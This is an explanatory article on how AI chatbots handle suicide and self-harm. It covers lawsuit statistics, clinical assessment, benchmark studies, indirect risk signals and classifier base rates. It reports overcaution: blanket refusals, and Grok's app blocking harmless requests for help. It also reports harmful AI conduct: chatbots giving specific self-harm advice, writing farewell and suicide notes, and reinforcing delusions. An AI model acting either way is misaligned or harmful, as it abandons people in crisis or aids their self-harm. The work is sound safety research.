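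The estimate also covers only one week. Multiplying it by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because people who returned to the subject in different weeks would be counted more than once. The estimate shows that a great many people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but they may have had those thoughts before they opened it. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", which is true as a percentage but doesn't help in deciding how many people need a safe answer.

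### Why the cases can't show the effect on suicide rates

Suppose that AI had no effect on suicide at all. The world rate is about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's weekly users died by suicide at that rate, the yearly number would be:

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000

That is nearly 1,400 a week. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT in the last days of their lives simply because they used it most weeks, and some would have told it that they wanted to die, in conversations their families would later find. A conversation about suicide on a dead person's phone is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death. A reply that gave instructions or praised the person's plan would be much stronger, though a court would still have to ask what would have happened without it.

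If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause 720 additional deaths a year, far more than the number of lawsuits. If it lowered the rate by 1%, it would prevent 720 deaths a year, which would not lead to any lawsuits. The 33 cases are compatible with both possibilities.

The figure of 72,000 is only a rough guide because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. The world average includes young children, who hardly ever die by suicide, and very old people, who have high rates in many countries. Both groups use ChatGPT less than young adults do. Rates also vary between countries and are much higher among men than women, so the expected number depends on where users live and how many are men. Depression may raise it, since people with suicidal thoughts had higher odds of being heavy AI users in Ueda's US survey. At 6 per 100,000 the expected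 number would be 48,000, and at 14, roughly the US rate, it would be 112,000. Even a large effect of AI would be undetectable within this range.

The number of lawsuits is an equally poor measure of whether the harm is growing. To sue, a family has to find the conversations, suspect the chatbot and get a lawyer to take the case. Many families may never unlock the phone, and so never see the conversations. The coordinated cases rose from 12 to 33 in ten months partly because law firms were looking into this kind of claim and other families learned from publicity that they could sue.

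A court considering one death has to decide whether the chatbot probably contributed to it, and can do so without knowing the effect on the suicide rate. Earlier suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI emphasises in the Raine case, make other causes more plausible but don't rule out the chatbot, because people already at risk are the most likely to act on a harmful reply. An overall effect of zero wouldn't show that the product was harmless, since ChatGPT could have contributed to 500 deaths and prevented another 500. A company that finds its assistant giving dangerous instructions can correct that without waiting for national statistics.

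### People who say a chatbot helped

Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. The best-known evidence is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Of these, 3%, about 30 people, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest, though people still turn to chatbots in a crisis, as those in Ajmani's study did.

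These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they have much the same weaknesses as the lawsuits. Suicidal thoughts often pass within hours or days, so a person who felt better after talking to a chatbot might have felt better anyway. The Replika survey recruited only people who had used the chatbot for more than a month, so it missed those who found it upsetting and quit early. It also missed any cases in which the chatbot failed and the user died. Lawsuits over deaths have a similar gap, because they leave out people whom a chatbot helped to survive.

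Most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide, so stopping those thoughts doesn't necessarily prevent a death. Replika may have saved the lives of some of the 30 students, but the survey can't show how many.

Patients at the Essen clinic were less positive. Most of those with depression who had used a chatbot in a personal crisis found it unhelpful. But they had all gone on to seek psychotherapy, and people whose crisis passed after talking to a chatbot may never have come to the clinic. The patients also reported how helpful the chatbot seemed, which can differ from its effect. A conversation can delay someone from self-harm until the danger has passed even if it feels useless, or do harm while feeling comforting.

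Chat logs could make accounts of both help and harm more reliable. If someone says a chatbot persuaded them to ring a friend, researchers could check the log for the suggestion and the phone's call history for the call. They would need to collect helpful and harmful cases by the same rules, for example by reviewing every crisis conversation from a random sample of consenting users.

### The data that could settle it

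The most direct test, assigning people at random to have an assistant or not and then comparing suicides, would need too many people to be practical. At 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, detecting a 10% change with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 18 million people in each group, followed for a year. Most people in the group without an assistant could also open ChatGPT on their phones.

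Non-fatal self-harm is common enough among people at high risk to study in a trial. If 15% of patients recently discharged from hospital after self-harm would harm themselves again within a year, a trial with about 2,030 patients in each group could detect a fall to 12%. The trial could compare two versions of an assistant that clinicians consider safe, or usual aftercare with and without such an assistant. It would show whether a particular design helps these patients, but not how ChatGPT affects all its users.

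To measure the effect on the whole population, researchers would need to link records of AI use to death certificates and hospital admissions, with users' consent or under strict legal safeguards. They would also need to know when each person started using the assistant, what it wrote, and whether the person already had suicidal thoughts. Without information about earlier suicidal thoughts, the data would mostly show that distressed people talk to chatbots about their distress. OpenAI and its competitors hold the conversations, while health services and governments hold the medical records, so neither group can do this research alone.

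Sudden changes in access to chatbots could help researchers learn whether chatbots affect self-harm. If the Florida court barred minors from ChatGPT, researchers could compare self-harm among teenagers there with self-harm in similar states, before and after the order. Deaths alone would be too few for this comparison. In a state with 80 suicides among minors in an ordinary year, chance would often move the total by about nine in either direction, enough to hide a 10% effect. Emergency visits for self-harm are far more numerous and would give a clearer answer. Researchers would also have to find out how many teenagers had switched to another chatbot.

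A company could create a better comparison by introducing a new safeguard in randomly chosen regions first. Independent researchers could then compare hospital visits in those regions with visits in regions that did not have it yet. The company would have to fix the dates and the outcome measure in advance and let the researchers publish whatever they found.

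## Deciding how to answer when self-harm comes up

A company has to decide how its assistant should reply to suicidal users before anyone can measure the assistant's effect on suicide. The company can draw on clinical practice, which grew out of conversations between people, and on studies that grade chatbots' replies. Those studies don't track what happens to people who read the replies.

### The possible replies

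When a message involves suicide or self-harm, the assistant can answer in full, answer in part and add support, ask whether the person is safe, refuse, or refer the person to human help. One reply can combine several of these. A student who asks how many people die by suicide each year should simply get the figure. If someone describes a painful breakup and then asks for details that could be used for self-harm, the assistant should leave out those details and respond to the distress.

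Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude app in *System Prompts*. A version from April 2026 made a similar distinction. Claude was to answer factual questions about suicide, then note that the topic is sensitive and offer to help find support. If the person had mentioned distress and asked for information they could use to hurt themselves, Claude was to withhold it and talk about the distress.

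Other companies chose differently. Saltz and Leibowicz compared six developers' public policies as of February 2026. Google's policy was to redirect the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation when its filter judged that a message very probably concerned self-harm. OpenAI had ChatGPT express empathy, suggest crisis lines, and sometimes offer a grounding exercise, which turns a person's attention to what they can see and hear around them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no published policy on self-harm.

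### What clinicians do

A clinician who suspects that a patient is suicidal asks about it directly. Many clinicians use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions that helps different services describe the severity of risk in the same terms. The clinician finds out whether the patient has a plan, intends to act on it, has attempted suicide before and has access to the means. They also ask what protects the patient, such as reasons for living, close relationships or current treatment. Someone with many risk factors can still have strong protective factors, and a clinician can often strengthen them.

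The two of them then write a safety plan. It lists the patient's warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and emergency numbers, and says how to keep the means of suicide out of easy reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to ring a crisis line is not a safety plan.

Asking about suicide does not appear to plant the idea, although people often worry that it will. Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, cite a 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues as evidence that asking in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They also cite an analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide explicitly worked better than those that avoided the subject. This evidence concerns questions from people, and a chatbot's question could have a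 different effect, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to plant the idea.

Answers to questions about suicide are useful mainly for deciding what to do next, and they do not make suicide predictable. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

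Experts disagree about how much of this a chatbot should attempt. Anthropic's April 2026 instructions told Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspected a crisis, and to express concern and offer resources instead. This conflicts with clinical practice, but a chatbot that asks about intent, plans and means has begun a clinical assessment with no clinician there to act on the result. Chatbots have also judged severity poorly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini underrated the most urgent cases and overrated the least urgent, compared with clinicians.

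Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a report on the model's tests), published later in 2026, described it as an improvement that the model more often asked users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. The two positions are compatible if the assistant asks one plain question and leaves the full interview to a professional. Crisis services already train members of the public, such as teachers and neighbours, to do something similar. In QPR (question, persuade, refer) training, they learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and direct them to it. QPR is a more realistic model for an assistant than a psychiatrist's assessment.

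### The argument for withholding information about methods

The argument has four premises:

1. Many suicidal crises are brief.
2. A person who can't easily reach the means of suicide during a crisis is more likely to survive it.
3. Ready information about a method makes the means easier to use, so withholding it works partly like putting the means out of reach.
4. A refusal will delay or discourage at least some people, even if they could find the information elsewhere.

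If all four are true, an assistant that withholds such information from people who may be at risk will prevent some deaths.

Specialists commonly view suicidal crises as brief. In The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025), the researcher Canca described suicidal episodes as often fleeting and said that withholding the means during one can save a life. She suggested that a waiting period might be appropriate before a chatbot gave details about self-harm methods, even to people with legitimate reasons. Her remark is expert opinion, not data. Some people have suicidal thoughts for years, but a delay can still matter if crises are brief for enough people.

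The premise about access has better support. Saltz and Leibowicz list restricting access to lethal means among the evidence-based ways to protect people, so it belongs in a safety plan.

The case for restricting access to objects applies less strongly to information, because declining to describe something is different from making it physically harder to get. Still, the World Health Organization advises against detailed descriptions of suicide methods in public communication, so the idea that such detail can be dangerous is well established. It is still unknown how much safer a person is when a chatbot withholds it.

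### Information that is already public

The most common objection is to the last premise. Libraries and websites already have this information, so a refusal may only send the person to a search engine, where nobody will ask how they are.

The objection is right about general facts, but much less convincing for instructions. National suicide rates are in every public health report, and an assistant that refuses to give them protects almost no one. Someone looking for instructions through a search engine has to find, compare and interpret pages, which takes time and concentration. Search engines have also shown crisis numbers alongside such queries for more than a decade. A chatbot can select and combine the information itself, as it does when helping with everyday tasks, fit the result to the person's circumstances and answer every follow-up question. The Star reports that chatbots also volunteered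 to add detail and to personalise what they had written.

People also confide in chatbots, often over many weeks, in a way they wouldn't with a search engine. This can make a chatbot's answer about self-harm feel like permission.

A sensible rule therefore depends on how much an answer would help someone harm themselves, and on what the person has said. Statistics, warning signs and the effects of prevention laws are nearly always safe to discuss. Comparisons of how deadly methods are, and anything resembling instructions, are not. An assistant can withhold these from everyone because it can't check who is asking, and a researcher who needs figures on lethality can easily get them from a journal.

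Avoiding any mention of self-harm methods becomes awkward when the assistant is trying to help someone make their home safer. A clinician would discuss the particular means the patient has thought about, but Anthropic's April instructions told Claude not to name any method even then, in case the mention triggered the user. The assistant can still ask, without suggesting a method, whether there is anything nearby that the person has thought of using and whether someone could take it away for now.

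### Why refusing everything also does harm

A blanket refusal is easy to build and looks cautious, but it can make a person who has just said for the first time that they want to die feel that even a machine won't talk to them. Judd and colleagues argue that sudden withdrawal can feel like stigma and discourage people from seeking help again. Users may also learn that mentioning suicide ends the conversation and stop mentioning it, which leaves the assistant with less information for deciding how to respond.

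Judd and colleagues measured this kind of withdrawal. They had 43 US clinicians and trainees play fictional clients who revealed one more risk factor with each message, such as a past suicide attempt or a feeling of hopelessness. The participants graded 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025. Nearly all the replies expressed empathy, but only 41% named a specific source of help and 14% invited the person to keep talking. These invitations became less common as the risk factors accumulated, and by the seventh message one was only 16% as likely as at the start. Few people use this model, and others may behave differently.

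An assistant that constantly invites people to keep talking can encourage dependence. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic dropped its rules against Claude doing this, according to an AI-written summary of the changes quoted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026). A company could reasonably keep such a rule for chats about paperwork and suspend it when someone may be in danger.

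Refusals also affect people who are not at risk themselves, such as a mother who wants to know how to talk to a son who self-harms, a nurse preparing a class, or a novelist writing about grief. Anthropic tests Claude on harmless requests like these, as well as on dangerous and ambiguous ones, and says it aims to avoid both over-refusing and over-sharing. In its tests, Fable 5.1 in the Claude app refused 0.45% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, so a model can be cautious about methods and still answer most harmless requests.

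### How chatbots have answered

*Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (Psychiatric News, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide on a five-level scale by how risky it would be to answer them directly. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which produced 9,000 replies.

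ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered questions at the highest risk level, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered those at the lowest. They handled the levels in between less well, and were statistically as likely to answer low-, medium- and high-risk questions as very-low-risk ones. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions. Gemini's overall odds of answering directly were about a tenth of ChatGPT's, so it avoided some dangerous answers but also withheld harmless ones.

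Several of the same researchers repeated the test in March 2026 with newer models and added Grok and Llama (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*). They put the questions to each model through both its public app and the interface that other companies use to build it into their own products, and collected 30,000 replies.

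| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers in the apps | Direct answers through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |

ChatGPT's app answered 41% of the high-risk questions, roughly half the earlier share. But it answered 6% of the very-high-risk ones, while the 2025 version had answered none. OpenAI has since reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in its own suicide and self-harm tests.

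The difference between the columns matters to anyone building a product on one of these models. Much of the caution users see in an app comes from instructions and filters that the developer adds to the model, and a company that uses the model directly has to add its own.

Grok's app made the opposite mistake. The researchers asked it two plainly worded questions seeking advice about suicidal thoughts, 100 times each, and never got a direct answer. Grok answered both questions every time through the developer interface, so something in the app was probably blocking answers to people it should have helped. Every model answered a question about how to help a suicidal friend every time in both settings.

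Cantor and colleagues acknowledge that "direct" is a crude measure. It does not record how harmful an answer was, and it puts a curt refusal in the same category as a kind reply that encourages the person to get help. About a third of the direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions did not mention a crisis line or a professional.

Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, gave six models from 2025 single messages that would oblige a US therapist to stop and assess the danger. Some messages were about suicide, and others were about violence, abuse, psychosis or neglect. Clinicians checked whether each reply named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the person to seek help, gave a specific resource, and invited them to continue.

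Claude had the highest overall score, 0.88 out of 1, followed by Gemini with 0.67 and DeepSeek with 0.60. ChatGPT, Grok and Llama scored below 0.5. ChatGPT expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek help in every reply, but it never invited them to keep talking. When a user said they intended to end their pain, it replied that it couldn't offer the support they needed and told them to talk to someone, but didn't say whom to call. Grok usually invited the person to keep talking but never gave a specific resource.

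These rankings are not very reliable. Santos and colleagues report 30 replies per model, but nearly all the scores for single behaviors are multiples of one sixth, so each may be based on only about six replies. The models are also out of date. The more durable finding is that a reply can sound caring and still leave out the practical help. A developer who tests only for tone would miss that omission.

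### Advice that clinicians dispute

Self-help material often advises people who self-harm to substitute a milder physical discomfort, so chatbots have repeated this advice. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic calls these substitutes "clinically contested" and says research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. It counts it as progress that the model suggests them less often. In its April instructions, Anthropic had gone further and banned these suggestions on the grounds that the substitutes reinforce self-destructive behavior.

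One argument for suggesting substitutes for self-harm is that dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), among the best-supported treatments for self-harm and suicide attempts, teaches patients to use other coping skills when the urge comes. Some of these skills involve a strong physical sensation, while others use exercise, slow breathing or muscle relaxation. However, the evidence supports the whole treatment, which includes a therapist and months of practice, and doesn't show what any one skill contributes. It is therefore unclear whether substitutes help or do harm without the rest of the treatment.

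An assistant doesn't need to settle this question to offer slow breathing or muscle relaxation, which involve no discomfort. It can suggest that the person ask a therapist about other techniques. If someone says their DBT therapist taught them a particular skill, the assistant has no good reason to tell them to stop using it.

Validation is also disputed. DBT therapists acknowledge what self-harm does for a patient, such as calming unbearable feelings, while teaching the patient to manage without it. Anthropic lists the same acknowledgement as a weakness in Fable 5.1, even though the model always went on to discourage self-harm. A therapist makes the remark as one step in a long treatment, but a chat user may take away only that self-harm works. The assistant can say that the feelings sound unbearable without commenting on how well self-harm relieves them.

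Fable 5.1 also sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help. Some of these fears are realistic. A crisis line may call emergency services if it believes someone is in immediate danger, so the assistant should not promise that a call will stay confidential. It can say that rules differ between services and that the person can ask about them at the start of the call.

### One message at three levels of risk

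Suppose Daniel is working on his tax form with the assistant and writes, "I can't do this any more." The right reply depends on what he has already said.

| Risk | What Daniel has said | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | He has been on the form for an hour and has never mentioned suicidal thoughts. | "An hour is a long time on that form. Have you had enough of the form, or is it more than that?" | "I can't continue this conversation. Please contact a crisis line." |
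| Medium | Last night he wrote that he sometimes wishes he wouldn't wake up, but that he had no plan. | "The form can wait. Last night you said you sometimes wish you wouldn't wake up. Are you thinking about suicide now?" | "That makes sense after the year you've had. Let's finish the last two questions." |
| High | A few minutes ago he wrote that he intends to end his life tonight. | "You may be in danger right now. Please call emergency services or this crisis line. Who could come and be with you?" | "This stays between us. Tell me what led up to it." |

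If Daniel's risk is low, he probably means the form, and a crisis notice would teach him not to complain about paperwork. Asking what he means takes a few seconds and lets him say if something worse is wrong. If he means the form, the assistant can suggest a break and save his work.

At medium risk, the bad reply sounds sympathetic but agrees that his situation is hopeless, then carries on as if he had said nothing. The good reply refers to his own words when it asks whether he is thinking of harming himself, so the question doesn't seem abrupt. If he says yes, the assistant should give him a crisis line and ask whether he might act on the thoughts soon. If he might, it should treat the risk as high. If he says he has no such thoughts, it can still suggest that he ring his sister this evening and tell his doctor about last night.

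When he is at high risk, he needs to reach a person quickly. The reply is short because someone in that state may not be able to take in a list. In a real product, it would include the number to call in his country. The bad reply makes a promise the company may not be able to keep and spends time on his history. A refusal would be just as bad. Once he has answered, the assistant can ask him to move away from anything he had thought of using to hurt himself.

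If he says he won't call anyone, the assistant should stay in the conversation and make the step smaller, as it did with the envelope, perhaps by helping him write a one-line text asking his sister to come over now.

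## Noticing danger behind a request for ordinary help

Daniel's messages were easy to interpret once he had written about wanting to die, but many people in danger never write anything so clear. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman, who has since died, who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Other people hide such thoughts from the chatbot too, and ask it only for help with a letter. The assistant then has to rely on indirect risk signals, which are details in a conversation that suggest the user is in danger even though they haven't said so.

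### The same request from two people

The US National Institute of Mental Health lists saying goodbye, giving away important possessions and making a will among the warning signs of suicide. But lawyers also recommend that nearly every adult make a will. *Why Many Americans Avoid Talking About Death* (Werner, 2026) cites a 2025 Caring.com survey in which 76% of US adults did not report having one. *It's time to get more comfortable with talking about dying* (Lamb, 2026) reports that palliative care physicians want patients and families to talk about death more openly. An assistant that treated every mention of death as a warning sign would discourage such conversations.

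The request alone therefore reveals little about the danger. The text around it is more useful.

| Request | Probably ordinary | Worth a question |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a will | The user has just had a baby or bought a flat. | The user gives no reason, wants it finished by the weekend and has sounded hopeless. |
| Write a letter to the family | The letter is for a wedding or after a quarrel. | The letter says goodbye and apologises for being a burden. |
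| List accounts and passwords | The user is going into hospital for an operation. | The user has also been cancelling plans and looking for a new home for a pet. |
| Write a story about a suicide | The user discusses the plot and the other characters. | The character has the user's own job, family and recent troubles. |

The most useful details are the reason for the request, its timing, and what the person says about the future. Someone who asks for help with a will and then for a packing list for an August trip probably expects to be alive then. A change from the person's usual behavior also matters, as does anything they said earlier about being a burden or wanting to disappear.

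None of these details is reliable alone. A dying man has good reason to write goodbye letters, many novelists give a character their own job, and someone who has booked a holiday can still be suicidal. The details are based on clinical warning signs and common sense, and they justify asking the person a question but are not enough to draw a conclusion.

Suppose Daniel, who once hid a tax letter for three weeks, asks for a list of all his bills so that his sister can take them over. This could be progress. But if he has also said that next month's deadlines won't matter, the assistant should ask what he means before it makes the list.

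### When a model treats a crisis as a task

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published a test of such situations in August 2026. It covered 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many designed to be difficult cases. The simulated users and the models exchanged over a million messages in more than 50,000 conversations.

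Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the effect of the others, such as writing fiction about suicide, is less clear. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves.

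The newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it, and they directed people to human support much more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chinese models did worse overall and were less likely to direct users to other people, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026).

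Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write fiction about a suicide when the details suggested that the suicide was the user's own. Accounts differ on how often they helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with such notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's own announcement says only a few instances of help with preparing for death remained, and gives farewell notes as the example. The problem was already known, since AP's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* had described suicide notes that ChatGPT wrote for researchers in 2025.

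Replies now often mix helpful and harmful content. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the requested story or farewell note anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which more often supplied the text without such advice, but adding a helpline number does not make a farewell note safe. A test that checks only for the number would pass that reply.

The likely cause is that a letter to someone's family looks like thousands of harmless letters in the model's training data, and users rate well-written letters highly. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios, "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task." ChatGPT allegedly helped Mathias Habib schedule posts to appear after his death, which would be the same kind of failure.

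Transluce also found that the companies' public apps were not generally safer than the models other developers build on, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. Cantor and colleagues had found the apps much more cautious than the models, but they asked single, direct questions about suicide, which a filter can recognise fairly easily. Transluce held long conversations in which the danger might lie in the details of a task. A company should therefore not assume that a filter that works on direct questions will also detect a worrying letter.

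Transluce chose many of its simulated users to be difficult, so its percentages don't estimate how often real users get such replies. It checked its automated judges against human labels and published the transcripts so that others can check the judges too.

### Signals that models miss

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports similar problems with single messages. The researchers sent about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets to five models, three times each, and a language model graded the 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Only 0.26% of replies from GPT-5 nano and 2.79% from Grok 4 Fast got the lowest grade. Most of the messages involved no crisis, so these overall rates obscure the worst results. When the message was about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok's replies were harmful.

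All five models did poorly when people hinted at danger or asked for information without saying why. They often gave neutral, accurate answers that did not address the person's safety, even to messages that a model could label as a crisis. A developer can therefore check for danger in a separate step, so that it does not compete with the request for a useful answer. Most of the five were small or fast versions, and newer models may do better.

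Experts also found the messages hard to sort. Four of them labelled a sample of 206 and reached only moderate agreement. When one expert labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labelled it as no crisis about half the time. A company that trains a classifier on such labels will also train it on the experts' disagreements.

Longer role plays had similar results. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini—Avoid Harm* (May 2026) reports tests in which trained clinicians graded every reply. Fifty clinicians designed the suicide test's 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The six models mostly avoided harmful replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, and GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the danger was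 obvious but was weaker on subtle early signs, GeekWire reports.

All the models did worse on eating disorders, which people often present as dieting, discipline or fitness. A request for a strict meal plan looks like any other planning task. mpathic discloses that it is paid to advise leading AI companies, including some whose models it may have tested, and says it applies the same standards to all of them. It still has a commercial interest in finding that models are improving but need more clinical help.

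Some safeguards react to the wrong signals. In tests of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but not in some higher-risk ones, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations whose user messages came from clinicians and crisis counsellors. One model returned an empty reply in 34.2% of the conversations that followed an escalating pattern, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

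A model can recognise a crisis and still not reply well. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers.

### One message or the whole conversation

A classifier that reads one message at a time is fast and cheap to run, and can work well on an explicit statement of intent. But it can't connect a remark about being a burden with a request, twenty messages later, to find a new home for a dog. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can link the two, though it is slower, costs more to run and may miss one bleak sentence among pages about a tax form. A company can use both, checking each message for explicit statements of intent and rereading the conversation whenever a request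 involves death, goodbyes or giving things away.

Chatbots often fail to make these connections. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the children's media charity Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where these existed. The chatbots often replied appropriately to a clear statement in a short exchange, but did much worse in longer conversations where symptoms emerged gradually. They missed clues that the testers called "missed breadcrumbs". They attributed symptoms to physical illness, followed side topics, and kept giving general advice when they should have urged the teenager to get help.

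Common Sense Media says that chatbots process each message somewhat independently. This describes their behavior better than it describes the technology, because a model normally receives the earlier messages along with the new one. The model probably had the clues but gave them too little weight, so letting it read more of the conversation would not fix the problem.

In the tests by Rein and colleagues, models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-message cases and 68.5% in longer ones, most of which had only three user messages. The gap may only mean that the longer cases were harder. The researchers also tried to identify where in a conversation the replies got worse, but they dropped that analysis because clinicians judging each turn agreed hardly more often than chance. Without such agreement, developers will struggle to train a classifier to recognize when to step in.

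### What memory adds and what it costs

Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations. An assistant with such notes could know that Daniel wrote last week about not wanting to wake up, which would make today's request for a list of bills more worrying. Notes can also show a change, such as when a man who always asked for help with job applications now asks only how to close his accounts. Without notes, the assistant sees only the current chat and can miss signs of danger spread over five conversations, none of which looks unusual by itself.

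A record of someone's suicidal thoughts is also highly private. A relative who shares the account might read it, a hacker might steal it, or a court might order the company to hand it over. Some of Zenny's users kept their questions vague for reasons like these, and people who know that the assistant stores what they say about suicide may stop mentioning it.

Old notes can also mislead an assistant. For example, a note about one bad night in March could lead it to treat a request for help with a will in November as a possible sign of danger. Common Sense Media adds that when a chatbot recalls sensitive subjects, teenagers can get the false impression that they have a continuing relationship with a therapist.

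A reasonable compromise would be for the company to keep a short note in the person's own words, without a label such as "suicidal", use it only for safety, and delete it after perhaps 30 days. The person could read the note and delete it sooner. Someone who wants to hide their plans could do so too, but the company would have to accept that, because the alternative is to keep secret files on users who seem distressed.

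### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier will be wrong most of the time when it flags someone, because so few users are at risk. Take OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users as the share at risk. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of these people and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. These two rates are illustrative and do not describe any real product. Among a million users, the results would be:

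| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are right is:

1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) = 12.5%

So about one flag in eight is correct. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. At that scale, the same classifier would produce over 10 million flags a week, about 9 million of them wrong.

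Catching all 1,500 people at risk would raise the share of correct flags only slightly, to 13.1%. Reducing wrong flags would help far more, but for half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 0.14% of the people who are not at risk.

Combining several signals is one way to notice the danger. Suppose that each of three signals, such as an unexplained hurry to make a will, is five times as common among people at risk as among others. If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds of risk by five. A starting probability of 0.15% rises to 0.7% with one signal, 3.6% with two and 16% with all three. If each signal appeared in a different message, a classifier that judged each message separately would never estimate the risk at more than 0.7%. In practice the signals overlap, since people who feel hopeless often also feel they are a burden, so the real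 increase would be smaller.

The 95% in this example is probably generous for indirect signals. Even clinicians, who can interview a patient face to face, are only moderately accurate at judging suicide risk. One standard measure is how often they rate a patient who later attempts suicide as higher risk than one who does not, where 50% is no better than guessing. For attempts within 90 days, the figure was 77% for outpatients and 60% in emergency departments, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) notes that more than half of those who die by suicide see a health professional in the month before. Predicting an attempt in the next 90 days is a different task from noticing that someone is in danger tonight,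 but both depend on what the person is willing to reveal.

### Asking the person or alerting someone else

With these figures, the classifier flags seven people wrongly for each one it flags correctly. Responding to a flag is therefore worthwhile only if it helps the person at risk more than it harms the other seven combined.

A gentle question easily meets this standard. It takes the seven a few seconds and may embarrass them, and it gives the eighth a chance to say what is wrong. An automatic alert to a relative or the police is much harder to justify. Seven families could receive a false alarm about someone's private conversations, and some of the seven might find police at the door. Saving one life would outweigh all of that, but few alerts would do so, because most people at risk would survive the week anyway and some relatives contribute to the person's distress. People who hear about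 the alerts may also stop confiding in the assistant.

Asking users about suicidal thoughts also gives the assistant better information. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 60% of the people at risk say yes and 1% of the others do. Then 855 people at risk and about 100 others would say yes, so about nine in ten of those who say yes would be at risk. At that point, it is easier to justify bringing in another person, preferably with the user's agreement.

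The other 570 people at risk would say no. A denial should reduce the assistant's concern but not end it, especially if the person then asks for something that fits the earlier signals.

### The cost to people who are not in danger

If every user had an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag each week, 41% would get at least one in a year. But people with depression would get more wrong flags than other users because they write more often about exhaustion, guilt and hopelessness, and some would face the same question month after month.

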